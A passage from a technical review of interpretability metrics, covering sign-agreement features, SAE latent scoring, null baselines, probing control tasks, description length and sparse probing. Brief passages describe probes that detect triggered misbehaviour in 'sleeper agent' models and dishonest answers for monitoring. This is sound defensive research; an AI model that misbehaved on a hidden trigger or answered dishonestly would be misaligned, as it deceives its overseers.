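$$\text{score}_d = \max\left(\frac{1 + p_+ - p_-}{2},\; \frac{1 - p_+ + p_-}{2}\right)$$

The first term is larger if the dimension tends to be positive on the concept, and the second is larger if it tends to be negative. The method keeps every dimension that scores at least 0.75, along with the sign it usually has on the concept.

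A new token's sign-agreement score is the fraction of the kept dimensions on which it has the expected sign. For example, suppose animal tokens are usually positive on dimensions 47, 512 and 1893 and negative on dimensions 203 and 678. A token that is positive on 47 and 512 and negative on the other three matches four of the five signs, so its score is 0.8. All dimensions count equally, and there are no weights to train.

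The formula for $p_-$ in the latest version of the paper appears to have the wrong denominator. It divides the number of positive non-concept tokens by the number of anchors, which would make $p_-$ about 2,600 for a Gemma dimension that is positive on half the vocabulary. It should divide by the number of non-concept tokens, as an earlier version does (Nalagatla, *Bag of Dims*).

With that correction, the score for a dimension is its balanced accuracy. If a positive sign counts as a prediction that the concept is present, $p_+$ is the share of concept tokens classified correctly and $1 - p_-$ is the share of other tokens classified correctly. Their average is $(1 + p_+ - p_-)/2$. For the latent in the worked example, it is

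$$\frac{1 + 0.80 - 0.012}{2} = 0.89$$

The earlier version calls this number an AUC, which is also correct because the ROC AUC of a unit with only two possible values equals its balanced accuracy. The ROC AUC of the dimension's original values could be higher or lower.

A single dimension can score 0.75 and still be far from selective. For example, it could have the expected sign on all 50 anchors and on half of the other 262,000 tokens. The method does not require each dimension to be selective because it combines many weak signals. If ten dimensions each had the expected sign on 75% of concept tokens and 25% of other tokens, and their errors were independent, counting their matches would give a ROC AUC of 0.99.

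Nalagatla and colleagues support the assumption of independence by measuring the mutual information between the signs of pairs of dimensions. Across random pairs, the average was below 0.004 bits in every language model they tested, out of a possible 1 bit. This supports the assumption less than it seems to, because the dimensions kept for a concept are not a random sample, and their errors could be correlated even if most pairs in the model are almost independent.

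### Results on single tokens and running text

The main experiments cover 175 concepts, including animals, emotions, numbers, professions and parts of computer code. On average, the best single dimension for a concept scored between 0.85 and 0.88 in each of four language models. In three of the models, every concept had a dimension that scored at least 0.75. In the fourth, Mistral 7B, 168 of 171 concepts did. Concepts with clear boundaries, such as physics terms and countries, were among the easiest to detect, while "bird", "sadness" and "greeting" were among the hardest.

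Combining dimensions helped a great deal. In a test on Gemma 3-4B, Nalagatla and colleagues built each feature from 80% of the anchors and used it to separate the remaining anchors from 20,000 other tokens. The average ROC AUC was 0.990. With negatives that were close in meaning, such as food and body parts for animals, the average was 0.977, so the features do more than separate animals from punctuation and code.

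An isolated token is an artificial input, since a model normally reads words in context. When the researchers applied the same features unchanged to running text, the ROC AUC was between 0.82 and 0.96, depending on the model. (An appendix gives the range as 0.81 to 0.95.) Some loss is expected, because about 42% of dimensions changed sign when the token appeared in context, though most of them had values close to zero.

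A good result on running text could come from recognising particular words, so Nalagatla and colleagues tested 77 ambiguous words. They compared each word's score in a sentence that used the sense matching the concept with its score in a sentence that used another sense. "Train" matched 93% of the expected signs for vehicles when it meant a vehicle, but 45% when it meant training a network. The matching sense scored higher in 81% to 83% of usable cases in three models and in 69% in the fourth, where guessing would give 50%.

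The features are therefore sensitive to meaning, but the effect is usually small. The average difference between the two sentences was 0.015 to 0.044, and some words showed the opposite effect. "Copper", for example, matched the concept of metals better in the sentence where it did not mean the metal. Someone using these features on real text can expect them to depend mostly on the word and only partly on its sense.

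### The best of many units

A model has thousands of dimensions, so the one that best matches a list of tokens can score well by chance, even if the list is meaningless. Nalagatla and colleagues measured this by replacing the anchors with random tokens and repeating the search 100 times. The best dimension then scored about 0.63 to 0.65, depending on the model. This is the null baseline for the method, so a best score of 0.65 is not evidence that a dimension represents the concept.

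A short calculation gives almost the same number. Take a dimension that is positive on half the vocabulary, and 50 random anchors. The share of anchors on which it is positive has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/50} = 0.071$, so $(1 + p_+ - p_-)/2$ has a standard deviation of 0.035. With 2,560 independent dimensions, the luckiest one should be about 3.7 standard deviations from 0.5 in one direction or the other. Its score should therefore be about

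$$0.5 + 3.7 \times 0.035 = 0.63$$

A dimension chosen in advance would average only 0.53.

The baseline also depends heavily on the number of anchors. With 11 anchors, a balanced dimension has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having the same sign on all of them. Among 2,560 dimensions, two or three should do so by chance, and each would score about 0.75, the threshold for keeping a dimension. In the held-out test on Gemma, the median concept had only 11 single-token anchors, and a feature built from random anchors kept 5 dimensions. Real concepts kept a median of 41, so the result still holds, but a baseline of 0.63 to 0.65 is valid only for concepts with about 50 anchors.

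SAE latents have a lower chance level than residual dimensions because they fire rarely. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, each of which fires on 1% of tokens regardless of the concept. On 50 random anchors, the top latent would probably fire on five by chance, giving a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.10 − 0.01)/2 = 0.55. This is well below the figure for residual dimensions, even though there are more than six times as many latents. A score of 0.63 would be clearly better than chance for this SAE but not for the residual stream, so a null baseline has to use the same kind of unit, number of candidates and number of examples as the score it is compared with.

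Choosing units on one set of examples and scoring them on another removes most of the problem. Ferrando and colleagues did this by dividing their entities into training, validation and test sets. They also took each latent's lowest score across four types of entity, which helps because a latent would have to score high by chance on all four.

### The random-weights control

Another concern is that the signs reflect a transformer's architecture rather than what it learned. To check this, Nalagatla and colleagues ran the same search on three models with random weights. The table gives the average score of the best dimension for each concept. It includes two sets of figures for the trained models because the ones the paper lists beside the random-weight models do not match its main results.

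| Model | Random weights | Trained, as listed with the control | Trained, main results | Concepts reaching 0.75 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0.874 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0.877 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 0.854 | 11 of 175 |

All three of the lower figures for trained models appear in *Bag of Dims*, so the random-weights control was probably left over from that earlier version. That version fed each token to the model with nothing in front of it, while the latest adds the opening marker. Without the marker, the number of concepts detected in Gemma falls from 175 to 137. The random-weights figures may therefore come from a different procedure than the main results, and a fair comparison would use the same procedure for both.

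The conclusion probably holds, because the gap is large with either set of trained figures. For Qwen and Gemma, chance is enough to explain why the random-weights scores exceed 0.5, since the best of thousands of dimensions would score at least as high by luck. Nalagatla and colleagues instead attribute the excess to similarities between the input embeddings. Mistral's 0.679 is harder to explain, but its much smaller vocabulary may contain fewer of the listed words as single tokens, which would leave fewer anchors and raise the chance level.

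The control shows that training produces the sign patterns, but not the more controversial claim that individual dimensions are the natural units of the residual stream. If a concept shifts the activations along a direction spread over hundreds of dimensions, many of those dimensions will tend to have a consistent sign, and the same could be true after a random rotation. Rotating a trained model's activations and repeating the search would be a more direct test. If the scores stayed the same, the original dimensions would not be special.

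### Rare concepts

Balanced accuracy and $p_+ - p_-$, like the ROC AUC, do not change with the base rate, so a latent can have an excellent score and very low purity. If the concept in the worked example were ten times rarer and the latent's firing rates stayed the same, the latent's balanced accuracy would still be 0.89, but its purity would fall from 0.40 to 0.06.

The problem is worse when the negatives are a whole vocabulary. Suppose a concept has 50 tokens among Gemma's 262,000, and a sign feature detects 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.97, but it would flag about 2,620 tokens outside the concept and only 47 or 48 in it, so its purity would be under 2%.

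Ferrando and colleagues' 2% limit on firing in random text only partly helps with this. If the last tokens of known names made up 0.5% of ordinary text, a latent could fire on all of them, stay within the limit and still have a purity of only 25%. This may not matter for a latent meant to distinguish known from unknown names when a question is about a name. It would matter a great deal if someone ran the latent over all of a model's text and treated every firing as a recognised name.

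### Strong and weak activations

Counting treats a barely active unit the same as a strongly active one. If the 120 false positives in the worked example had an activation of 0.5 and the 80 true positives stayed at 5, the counts would not change, and the scores would still be 0.79 and 0.89. But ignoring activations below 1 would raise the purity from 0.40 to 1.00. Real latents can behave much like this, as the Arabic latent did.

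In a second experiment, Ferrando and colleagues looked for latents that distinguish questions a model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. They expected a difference in activation strength, so they switched to a t-statistic, which divides the difference between two mean activations by its standard error. The best latent they found in one Gemma chat model separated right from wrong answers with a ROC AUC of 0.73.

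Nalagatla and colleagues measured how much is lost by discarding strength in the residual stream. For 200 prompts, they replaced every value in the model's final activations with +1 or −1, according to its sign, and had the model predict the next token. The original top prediction still ranked first for 37% to 65% of prompts, depending on the model, and in the top five for 56% to 94%. With randomly permuted signs, both figures were 0%. Signs therefore carry much of the information needed for prediction, but discarding strength changed the top prediction for about half of the prompts or more in three of the four models.

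Using only the signs of the 800 dimensions with the largest values worked better than using all the signs. The original first choice then stayed first for 49% to 76% of prompts. This fits the view of Nalagatla and colleagues that a dimension's sign carries the content and its magnitude indicates how strongly the dimension expresses it. It is also a reason not to rely on counting alone, because choosing which signs to keep required the magnitudes.

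### The choice of zero

Unlike an SAE latent, a residual dimension has no natural zero. Suppose a dimension is 12 on every animal token and between 9 and 11 on all others. It is always positive, so its balanced accuracy for animals is 0.5, the same as a coin flip. Subtracting its mean of about 10 before taking the sign makes it positive on every animal token and about half of the others, which raises its balanced accuracy to about 0.75.

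Nalagatla and colleagues take signs relative to zero when they have anchors for a concept. When they search without labels, they subtract each dimension's mean first, because dimensions that are positive for nearly every token would otherwise make all tokens look similar.

The mean used for this purpose can be taken over isolated vocabulary tokens or over tokens in running text. On Gemma 3-4B, switching between the two reversed the sign of 48.5% of dimensions, close to the 50% expected from random signs, mainly because isolated tokens have much larger offsets from zero than tokens in context.

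When the researchers classified documents using a single sign feature, subtracting the mean from running text gave about four percentage points higher accuracy than subtracting the vocabulary mean. With 50 features, the difference was about one point. Which text the mean came from mattered far less, since means from unrelated collections of text were almost perfectly correlated. A sign-based score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports what was subtracted. If the score is meant to apply to running text, a mean over running text seems the better choice.

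### Latents that use both signs

Most SAEs allow only positive activations, so they need two latents for a pair of opposites, such as male and female. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, proposed an SAE that can use one latent for both. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the vector of values that the encoder computes before deciding which latents stay active, their rule is

$$z_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } |u_i| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest absolute values} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

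A standard TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values and sets any negative ones to zero. AbsTopK keeps large negative values as well. In an example from the AbsTopK paper, one latent is positive on the word "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

If a latent's activation can be positive or negative, "firing" could mean being non-zero, being positive or being negative, and the choice can completely change the latent's score. Suppose that, of 10,000 tokens, 100 refer to men and 100 to women. A latent has an activation of +5 on 90 of the tokens about men, −5 on 90 of the tokens about women and 0 on all other tokens.

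| What counts as firing | Balanced accuracy, men | Balanced accuracy, women | Purity, men | Purity, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any non-zero value | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Positive values only | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative values only | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Counting non-zero values makes the latent look like an excellent detector of both men and women, even though half of its firings for either concept are on the other. On a dataset of only men and women, the same count would make it look useless, because it is non-zero equally often on both. Counting only positive values gives the right answer for men but misses the latent's negative values on women.

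The solution is to count positive and negative firings separately and report a score for each. Taking the better polarity, as the sign method does for residual dimensions, works when a unit is always either positive or negative, but it fails here because this latent is usually zero. If "not positive" stood for women, it would include the 9,800 tokens about neither sex.

Researchers will face this problem more often if two-signed SAEs become common, but the evidence for them is mixed. Zhu and colleagues trained SAEs on four language models and found that AbsTopK usually reconstructed the activations more accurately than two standard designs with the same number of active latents. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK had a larger reconstruction error than TopK on the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. The paper suggests that differences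 in training may explain the conflicting results.

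## Probing accuracy and the control for memorization

Sign counts weight every chosen dimension equally. A probe on a whole layer learns a separate weight for each dimension, so it can detect a concept that no single dimension tracks well. This flexibility also makes its results harder to interpret, because the probe can do well by memorising facts about its training examples.

### Training and scoring a probe

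To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through the model and saves the activation vector $h$ at one layer for each example. For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe estimates the probability that the concept is present as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

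where $y_i$ is 1 if example $i$ contains the concept and 0 if it does not. The model's own weights stay fixed. The usual score is accuracy, the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly. The researcher has to measure it on examples kept out of training, because a linear probe with at least as many dimensions as training examples can almost always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones.

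High accuracy on new examples shows that the concept can be decoded from the layer, but not that any neuron or latent responds only to it. Suppose one unit has an activation of 1 for cats and cars, and another has an activation of 1 for cats and trees. A probe that adds the two and predicts "cat" when the total exceeds 1.5 is always right. But if cats, cars and trees are equally common, half of each unit's firings are on something other than a cat. Restricting the probe to a few latents makes it easier to tell which ones represent the concept.

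High accuracy also does not show that the model uses the concept, since the probe may pick up leftover information or a correlate. For example, Barez and colleagues note that word frequency correlates with part of speech. This does not matter for some purposes, such as an alarm, which only has to detect a state, whatever role the probe's direction plays in the model. They describe a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. Researchers built a linear detector from contrasting answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It identified the triggered behaviour with a ROC AUC above 0.99, although its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

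### Accuracy when the concept is rare

Accuracy is a poor measure for rare concepts. A classifier that outputs "yes" whenever the latent in the worked example fires is right on 80 + 9,780 = 9,860 of the 10,000 tokens, an accuracy of 98.6%. A classifier that always outputs "no" is right on 9,900 tokens, or 99.0%, even though it never detects the concept.

A classifier is more accurate than "always no" only if it has more true positives than false positives, which means a purity above 0.5. The latent has 80 true positives and 120 false positives, so it is less accurate. If half the tokens in the test set contained the concept, the latent's accuracy would equal its balanced accuracy, 89%, compared with 50% for "always no".

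ROC AUC and average precision both avoid the trap by considering every threshold. Average precision is

$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

where $P_n$ and $R_n$ are the purity and sensitivity at the $n$th threshold, going from the strictest to the loosest, and $R_0 = 0$. The latent has only two useful thresholds. Counting only firings gives a sensitivity of 0.80 and a purity of 0.40, and counting every token gives a sensitivity of 1 and a purity of 0.01. Its average precision is therefore 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.32, compared with about 0.01 for random scores. If the concept were ten times rarer, the average precision would fall to 0.05, while the ROC AUC would stay at 0.89.

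ROC AUC is better for comparisons across datasets with different base rates. Average precision is better for a probe that will search or monitor text where the concept is rare, but only if the test set has the same base rate as that text. On a balanced test set, the latent's average precision would be 0.89, which is no more informative about false alarms than its ROC AUC.

### Random labels for word types

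Neither measure shows whether a probe has memorised its answers. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe could identify the word "the" from the activations, output the memorised tag "determiner", and be right almost every time. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how accurate a probe can be by memorising. They studied ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, using the Penn Treebank, a collection of text in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

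Their control task assigns each distinct word, or word type, a random tag, drawn with the same tag frequencies as in the real data. Every occurrence of the word has that tag, whatever the context. For example, if "run" is assigned "adverb", it is tagged as an adverb in both "a run" and "they run". A probe of the same design, trained on these labels, can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, so it has to guess for words that did not appear in training. Control-task selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on these random ones.

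The table gives results, in percent, for ELMo's first layer above its word embeddings. The larger probes are multilayer perceptrons, which can learn nonlinear rules. The restricted linear probe has a weight matrix of rank 10, so it can use only 10 directions in the activations.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
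| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Accuracy on the real tags barely differs between the probes, but selectivity ranges from 4.2 to 33.0. The larger probes' 0.1-point advantage over the linear probe could easily come from memorisation. Shrinking them to 10 units barely reduced their accuracy and made them much more selective. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly disabling inputs during training, did not reliably help. Even the linear probe learned 71% of the random tags, so linearity alone does not prevent memorisation.

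The probes also made different mistakes. The larger probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag is singular proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suggest that it combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name, which the linear probe was less able to do.

The most selective probe is not always the best choice. In a second task, probes had to identify the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control, each word type followed one fixed rule, always pointing to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, giving a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but scored only 89.0% on the real task. The hidden-layer probe's extra accuracy may partly reflect real grammatical information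 that the simpler probe could not extract.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe for part of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang argue that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps the probe predict both the real and the random tags.

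### The choice of control

A selectivity score depends on which properties of the real labels the random labels preserve. If a concept appears in 1% of tokens and the random labels have the same frequency, the control probe can score 99.0% by predicting "no" for every token. The latent in the worked example would then have a selectivity of −0.4 percentage points, and even a perfect classifier would reach only 1.0. Computing selectivity from ROC AUC avoids this problem.

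*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two different controls for probes that predict which activation vectors, copied from a model's written-out reasoning, will restore a correct answer. Vectors from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only the position. One control gives every position its own random label, to measure what the probe decodes beyond position. The other shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position, to test whether the probe can distinguish successes from failures at that position. Against the second control, all 50 probes in the main analysis had positive selectivity, with averages of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Neither control is correct in general, because they test different things.

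Some recent controls probably reveal little about memorisation. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probes vision-language models for the answer to multiple-choice questions and gives each question a random letter as its control label. Selectivity was above 25 points at the position where the model produces its answer and below 10 at another. If the test questions did not appear in training, no probe could predict their random letters better than chance, however much it had memorised. Subtracting control accuracy then mostly subtracts the 25% expected from guessing.

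*Refit the Probe* (2026) shows the same pattern when whole sequences of labels are shuffled between inputs. On a task of tracking whether a count is odd or even, the real probes were almost perfect, while average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. Hewitt and Liang's control is more demanding because the same words appear in training and testing, so memorisation can raise a probe's control accuracy.

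A researcher can instead rule out memorisation by testing the probe only on words it did not see in training. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, argues that control tasks are unnecessary in this case. This is a good argument about memorisation, but a probe could still rely on a shortcut that carries over to new words, such as a common suffix.

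### Low selectivity in current models

A high selectivity score is easier to interpret than a low one. When selectivity is low, the probe may have memorised its answers, but the activations could still represent the concept. Li and Subramani (2025) illustrate this ambiguity in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, which probed 25 language models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. Their probes predicted a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and its lexeme, the dictionary word that "walk" and "walked" share. For the control, they gave each word form a random class.

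Linear probes for English inflection were about 90% accurate or better at every depth, but selectivity varied much more. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 0.912 at the start of the network to 0.971 a quarter of the way through, while selectivity rose from 0.041 to 0.516. Control accuracy, which is accuracy minus selectivity, therefore fell from 0.871 to 0.455. Almost nine tenths of the rise in selectivity came from the random labels becoming harder to learn, and the rest came from inflection becoming easier to decode.

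Lexemes were also easy to decode, especially in early layers, but their selectivity was much lower, staying below 0.19 for linear probes in English at every depth reported. Li and Subramani conclude that the high accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations, though they note that lexeme prediction has many more classes than inflection prediction, which could explain part of the difference.

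Another explanation is that the control is too similar to the task. Chinese words rarely change form, so almost every word form is its own lexeme, and the real labels are nearly as arbitrary as the random ones. A quarter of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, the linear probe identified Chinese lexemes with 98.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 0.000. A model that represented every Chinese word perfectly would get the same result, so a selectivity of zero is not evidence that the model lacks lexical identity information.

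*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection, that the selectivity measure wrongly assumes only the probe can learn a control task. Activations contain the identity of the word, so they contribute to control accuracy too. The paper tests a method that uses a learned prompt to get labels from the language model itself instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption about control tasks.

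In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used selectivity to follow how two Pythia models learned 12 concepts, measuring it at 19 points in training. They also measured how much of the loss gradient lay along each probe's directions, compared with a control probe. This share usually peaked at or before the steepest rise in selectivity. For several concepts, selectivity rose to a plateau while the share rose and fell, sometimes more than once. How well a probe decodes a concept is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the model's predictions depend on the probe's directions at that point in training.

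### Information and description length

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between decoding a property and learning the task. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property $T$ and the activations $R$. Any probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T\mid R)$$

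Here $H(T)$ is the entropy of the labels and $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's expected cross-entropy. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so by this standard one should always choose the best-performing probe, however complex.

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" replaces the control task with a control on the activations. It compares how much a probe learns from the full activations with how much it learns from a fixed vector for each word, which contains no context. For part of speech, the estimate was higher for BERT's activations than for the fixed vectors in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical dependencies, it was higher in every language tested, but by at most 12%.

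Pimentel and colleagues prove that a model's activations cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself. Their argument is mathematically sound, but mutual information is a poor measure of how a model organises information, because by this measure the raw text is at least as good as BERT's activations. They acknowledge the need for a formal account of how easily information can be extracted.

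*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) concludes that the two kinds of control, on labels and on activations, are equivalent if the control is random. It recommends using either one rather than a probe's cross-entropy alone. *Pareto Probing* (2020) instead treats accuracy and simplicity as goals to trade off.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine the two goals in one number. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. In the online version, the sender transmits a first block without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retraining after each block. If there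 are $B$ blocks and the first contains $m$ labels, the total is

$$L = m\log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B}\;\sum_{j\in\text{block }b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_b(y_j\mid h_j)}$$

where $q_b(y_j\mid h_j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$ gives to the correct label $y_j$, based on the activations $h_j$.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. If a probe trained on the first 100 gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on each of the rest, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152 = 237 bits. If another probe needs 500 examples to do as well, the total is 576 bits. Both probes could have the same final accuracy, but the pattern with the shorter code was easier to learn.

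Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using the probe with two large hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

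On the word embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the code for the random tags was much longer. Voita and Titov call accuracy wrong here, which is a little unfair. A random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag sometimes depends on the sentence, and these embeddings contain no context. The random tags are therefore easier to predict once the probe has seen enough examples. Their code is longer because the probe needs many more examples to learn them.

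A second version of the code includes the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights and removes units that add more bits than they save. On the word embeddings, it reduced the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones. This method finds a suitable probe size automatically, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to search for one by hand.

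Description length also separates trained models from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In a related part-of-speech test, replacing the weights above ELMo's embeddings with random ones lowered first-layer accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but lengthened the online code from 192 to 294 kilobits. This makes description length a better measure of how easily a concept can be extracted. But code lengths also depend on the amount of data and the type of probe, so they can be compared only when both are the same.

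### Probes trained on a few positive examples

Random word labels are of little use when the positive examples are a few whole documents, as is likely when monitoring a model for rare misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether many negative examples could compensate for having few positives. They trained probes to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and dishonest answers from those of Llama 3.3 70B. For each number of positives, they used either an equal number of negatives or a much larger number (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

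The extra negatives helped most when there were the fewest positives. The table gives the average improvement over balanced training for the five best probes on each task. The last column gives the change in sensitivity at a threshold where 1% of negatives are wrongly classified as positive.

| Task | Positive examples | Change in ROC AUC | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
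| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

The benefit did not clearly carry over to a different kind of spam. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on text messages, training on 1 to 10 positives with many negatives raised the ROC AUC by 0.012 but lowered sensitivity by 0.031. This suggests some of the improvement came from learning what the particular negatives looked like.

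They also had a language model write additional spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised the ROC AUC by 0.026 and sensitivity by 0.104 on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made results worse, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the synthetic emails.

These results are encouraging for early warning systems, but the tests were easier than real monitoring. Spam is a simple concept for a modern model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only examples for which the model appeared to know the correct answer. Half of the test examples were also positive.

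If one message in 10,000 were dishonest, a probe with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would raise more than 100 false alarms for every dishonest message it caught. A practical monitor would need a false-positive rate closer to 0.01%, and measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of honest test messages.

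## Classifying a concept with one or a few latents

Sparse probing restricts a probe to $k$ units in a layer, often just one. A good result then gives only limited evidence about those particular neurons or latents.

### How sparse probing works

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used sparse probes on the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They looked for more than 100 features, including programming languages, parts of speech and people's occupations. The simplest version of the method has four steps:

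1. Divide the labelled examples into a training set and a test set.
2. On the training set, compute each unit's mean activation on examples with and without the concept, and rank the units by the absolute difference.
3. Keep the top $k$ units and fit a logistic probe to their activations alone.
4. Score the probe on the test set.

The second step can miss the best unit because it depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose two latents fire only on the concept's examples, one with an activation of 50 on a tenth of them and the other with an activation of 4 on all of them. The first has a mean difference of 5 and ranks above the second, which has a mean difference of 4 but separates the concept perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tried other rankings. For small $k$, they used an algorithm that finds the provably best set of neurons, but only among those that had passed a filter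 based on mean differences.

The choice of negative examples matters just as much. Suppose the concept is politicians. If all the negatives are names of other people, a neuron for political content in general will look like a politician neuron. If the negatives are random tokens, a neuron for people in general will also look like one.

In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found features spread over several polysemantic neurons, such as the feature for the compound "social security". In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to a single context, such as Python code. They did not claim to prove that these neurons were monosemantic, because a probe tests a neuron only on the examples in its dataset.

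### What one latent shows that fifty do not

Suppose an SAE has no latent for dogs but has one for each of 50 equally common breeds, each firing only on its own breed. A probe with $k = 50$ identifies dogs perfectly. With $k = 1$, the best latent has a sensitivity of 2% and a balanced accuracy of 0.51. The SAE's code therefore contains the concept, although no single latent represents it.

A probe can score well at $k = 50$ even if all 50 latents are polysemantic, because their errors can cancel out. At $k = 1$ there are no other latents to cancel the errors, so every false positive counts against the latent. As with any probe, the result covers only the concepts in the test set.

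### F1 and the classifier that always says yes

Gurnee and colleagues scored their probes mainly by F1, which combines purity and sensitivity:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{purity} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{purity} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

The latent in the worked example has an F1 of 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / 1.20 = 0.53. F1 is close to the lower of the two numbers when they are far apart, so a latent needs both to be high to score well. Both numbers are still worth reporting. Gurnee and colleagues point out that high purity with low sensitivity suggests that the unit represents something narrower than the concept, such as French nouns rather than French. Low purity with high sensitivity suggests that it represents something broader or is polysemantic.

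The chance level of F1 depends on the base rate $b$. A classifier that labels every token positive has a sensitivity of 1 and a purity of $b$, so its F1 is $2b/(1+b)$. The table compares this score with the F1 of the latent from the worked example, assuming the latent's firing rates on tokens with and without the concept do not change with $b$.

| Base rate | F1 of the latent | F1 of always saying yes |
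|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.67 |

Requiring a latent to beat the always-positive classifier is a sensible minimum, because no latent that ignores the concept can be expected to do so. If a share $b$ of inputs contain the concept and a latent fires at random on a share $q$ of all inputs, its F1 is $2bq/(b+q)$, which is highest when $q = 1$. On a balanced test set, the always-positive classifier has an F1 of about 0.67, so a latent with an F1 of 0.6 is below the minimum.

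The requirement can also be too strict or too lenient, depending on the base rate. A latent that never fires outside the concept passes only if its sensitivity is above the base rate. On a balanced test set, where the base rate is 50%, such a latent would fail if it fired on 45% of the concept's examples. When the base rate is 1%, almost any latent with some connection to the concept would pass.

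Fitting a probe to a latent can also change its F1. The latent in the worked example has a purity of 0.40, so an ordinary logistic probe with the usual cutoff of 0.5 classifies every token as negative and has a sensitivity of zero. Recovering the F1 of 0.53 requires lowering the cutoff or giving positive examples more weight in training.

### From neurons to SAE benchmarks

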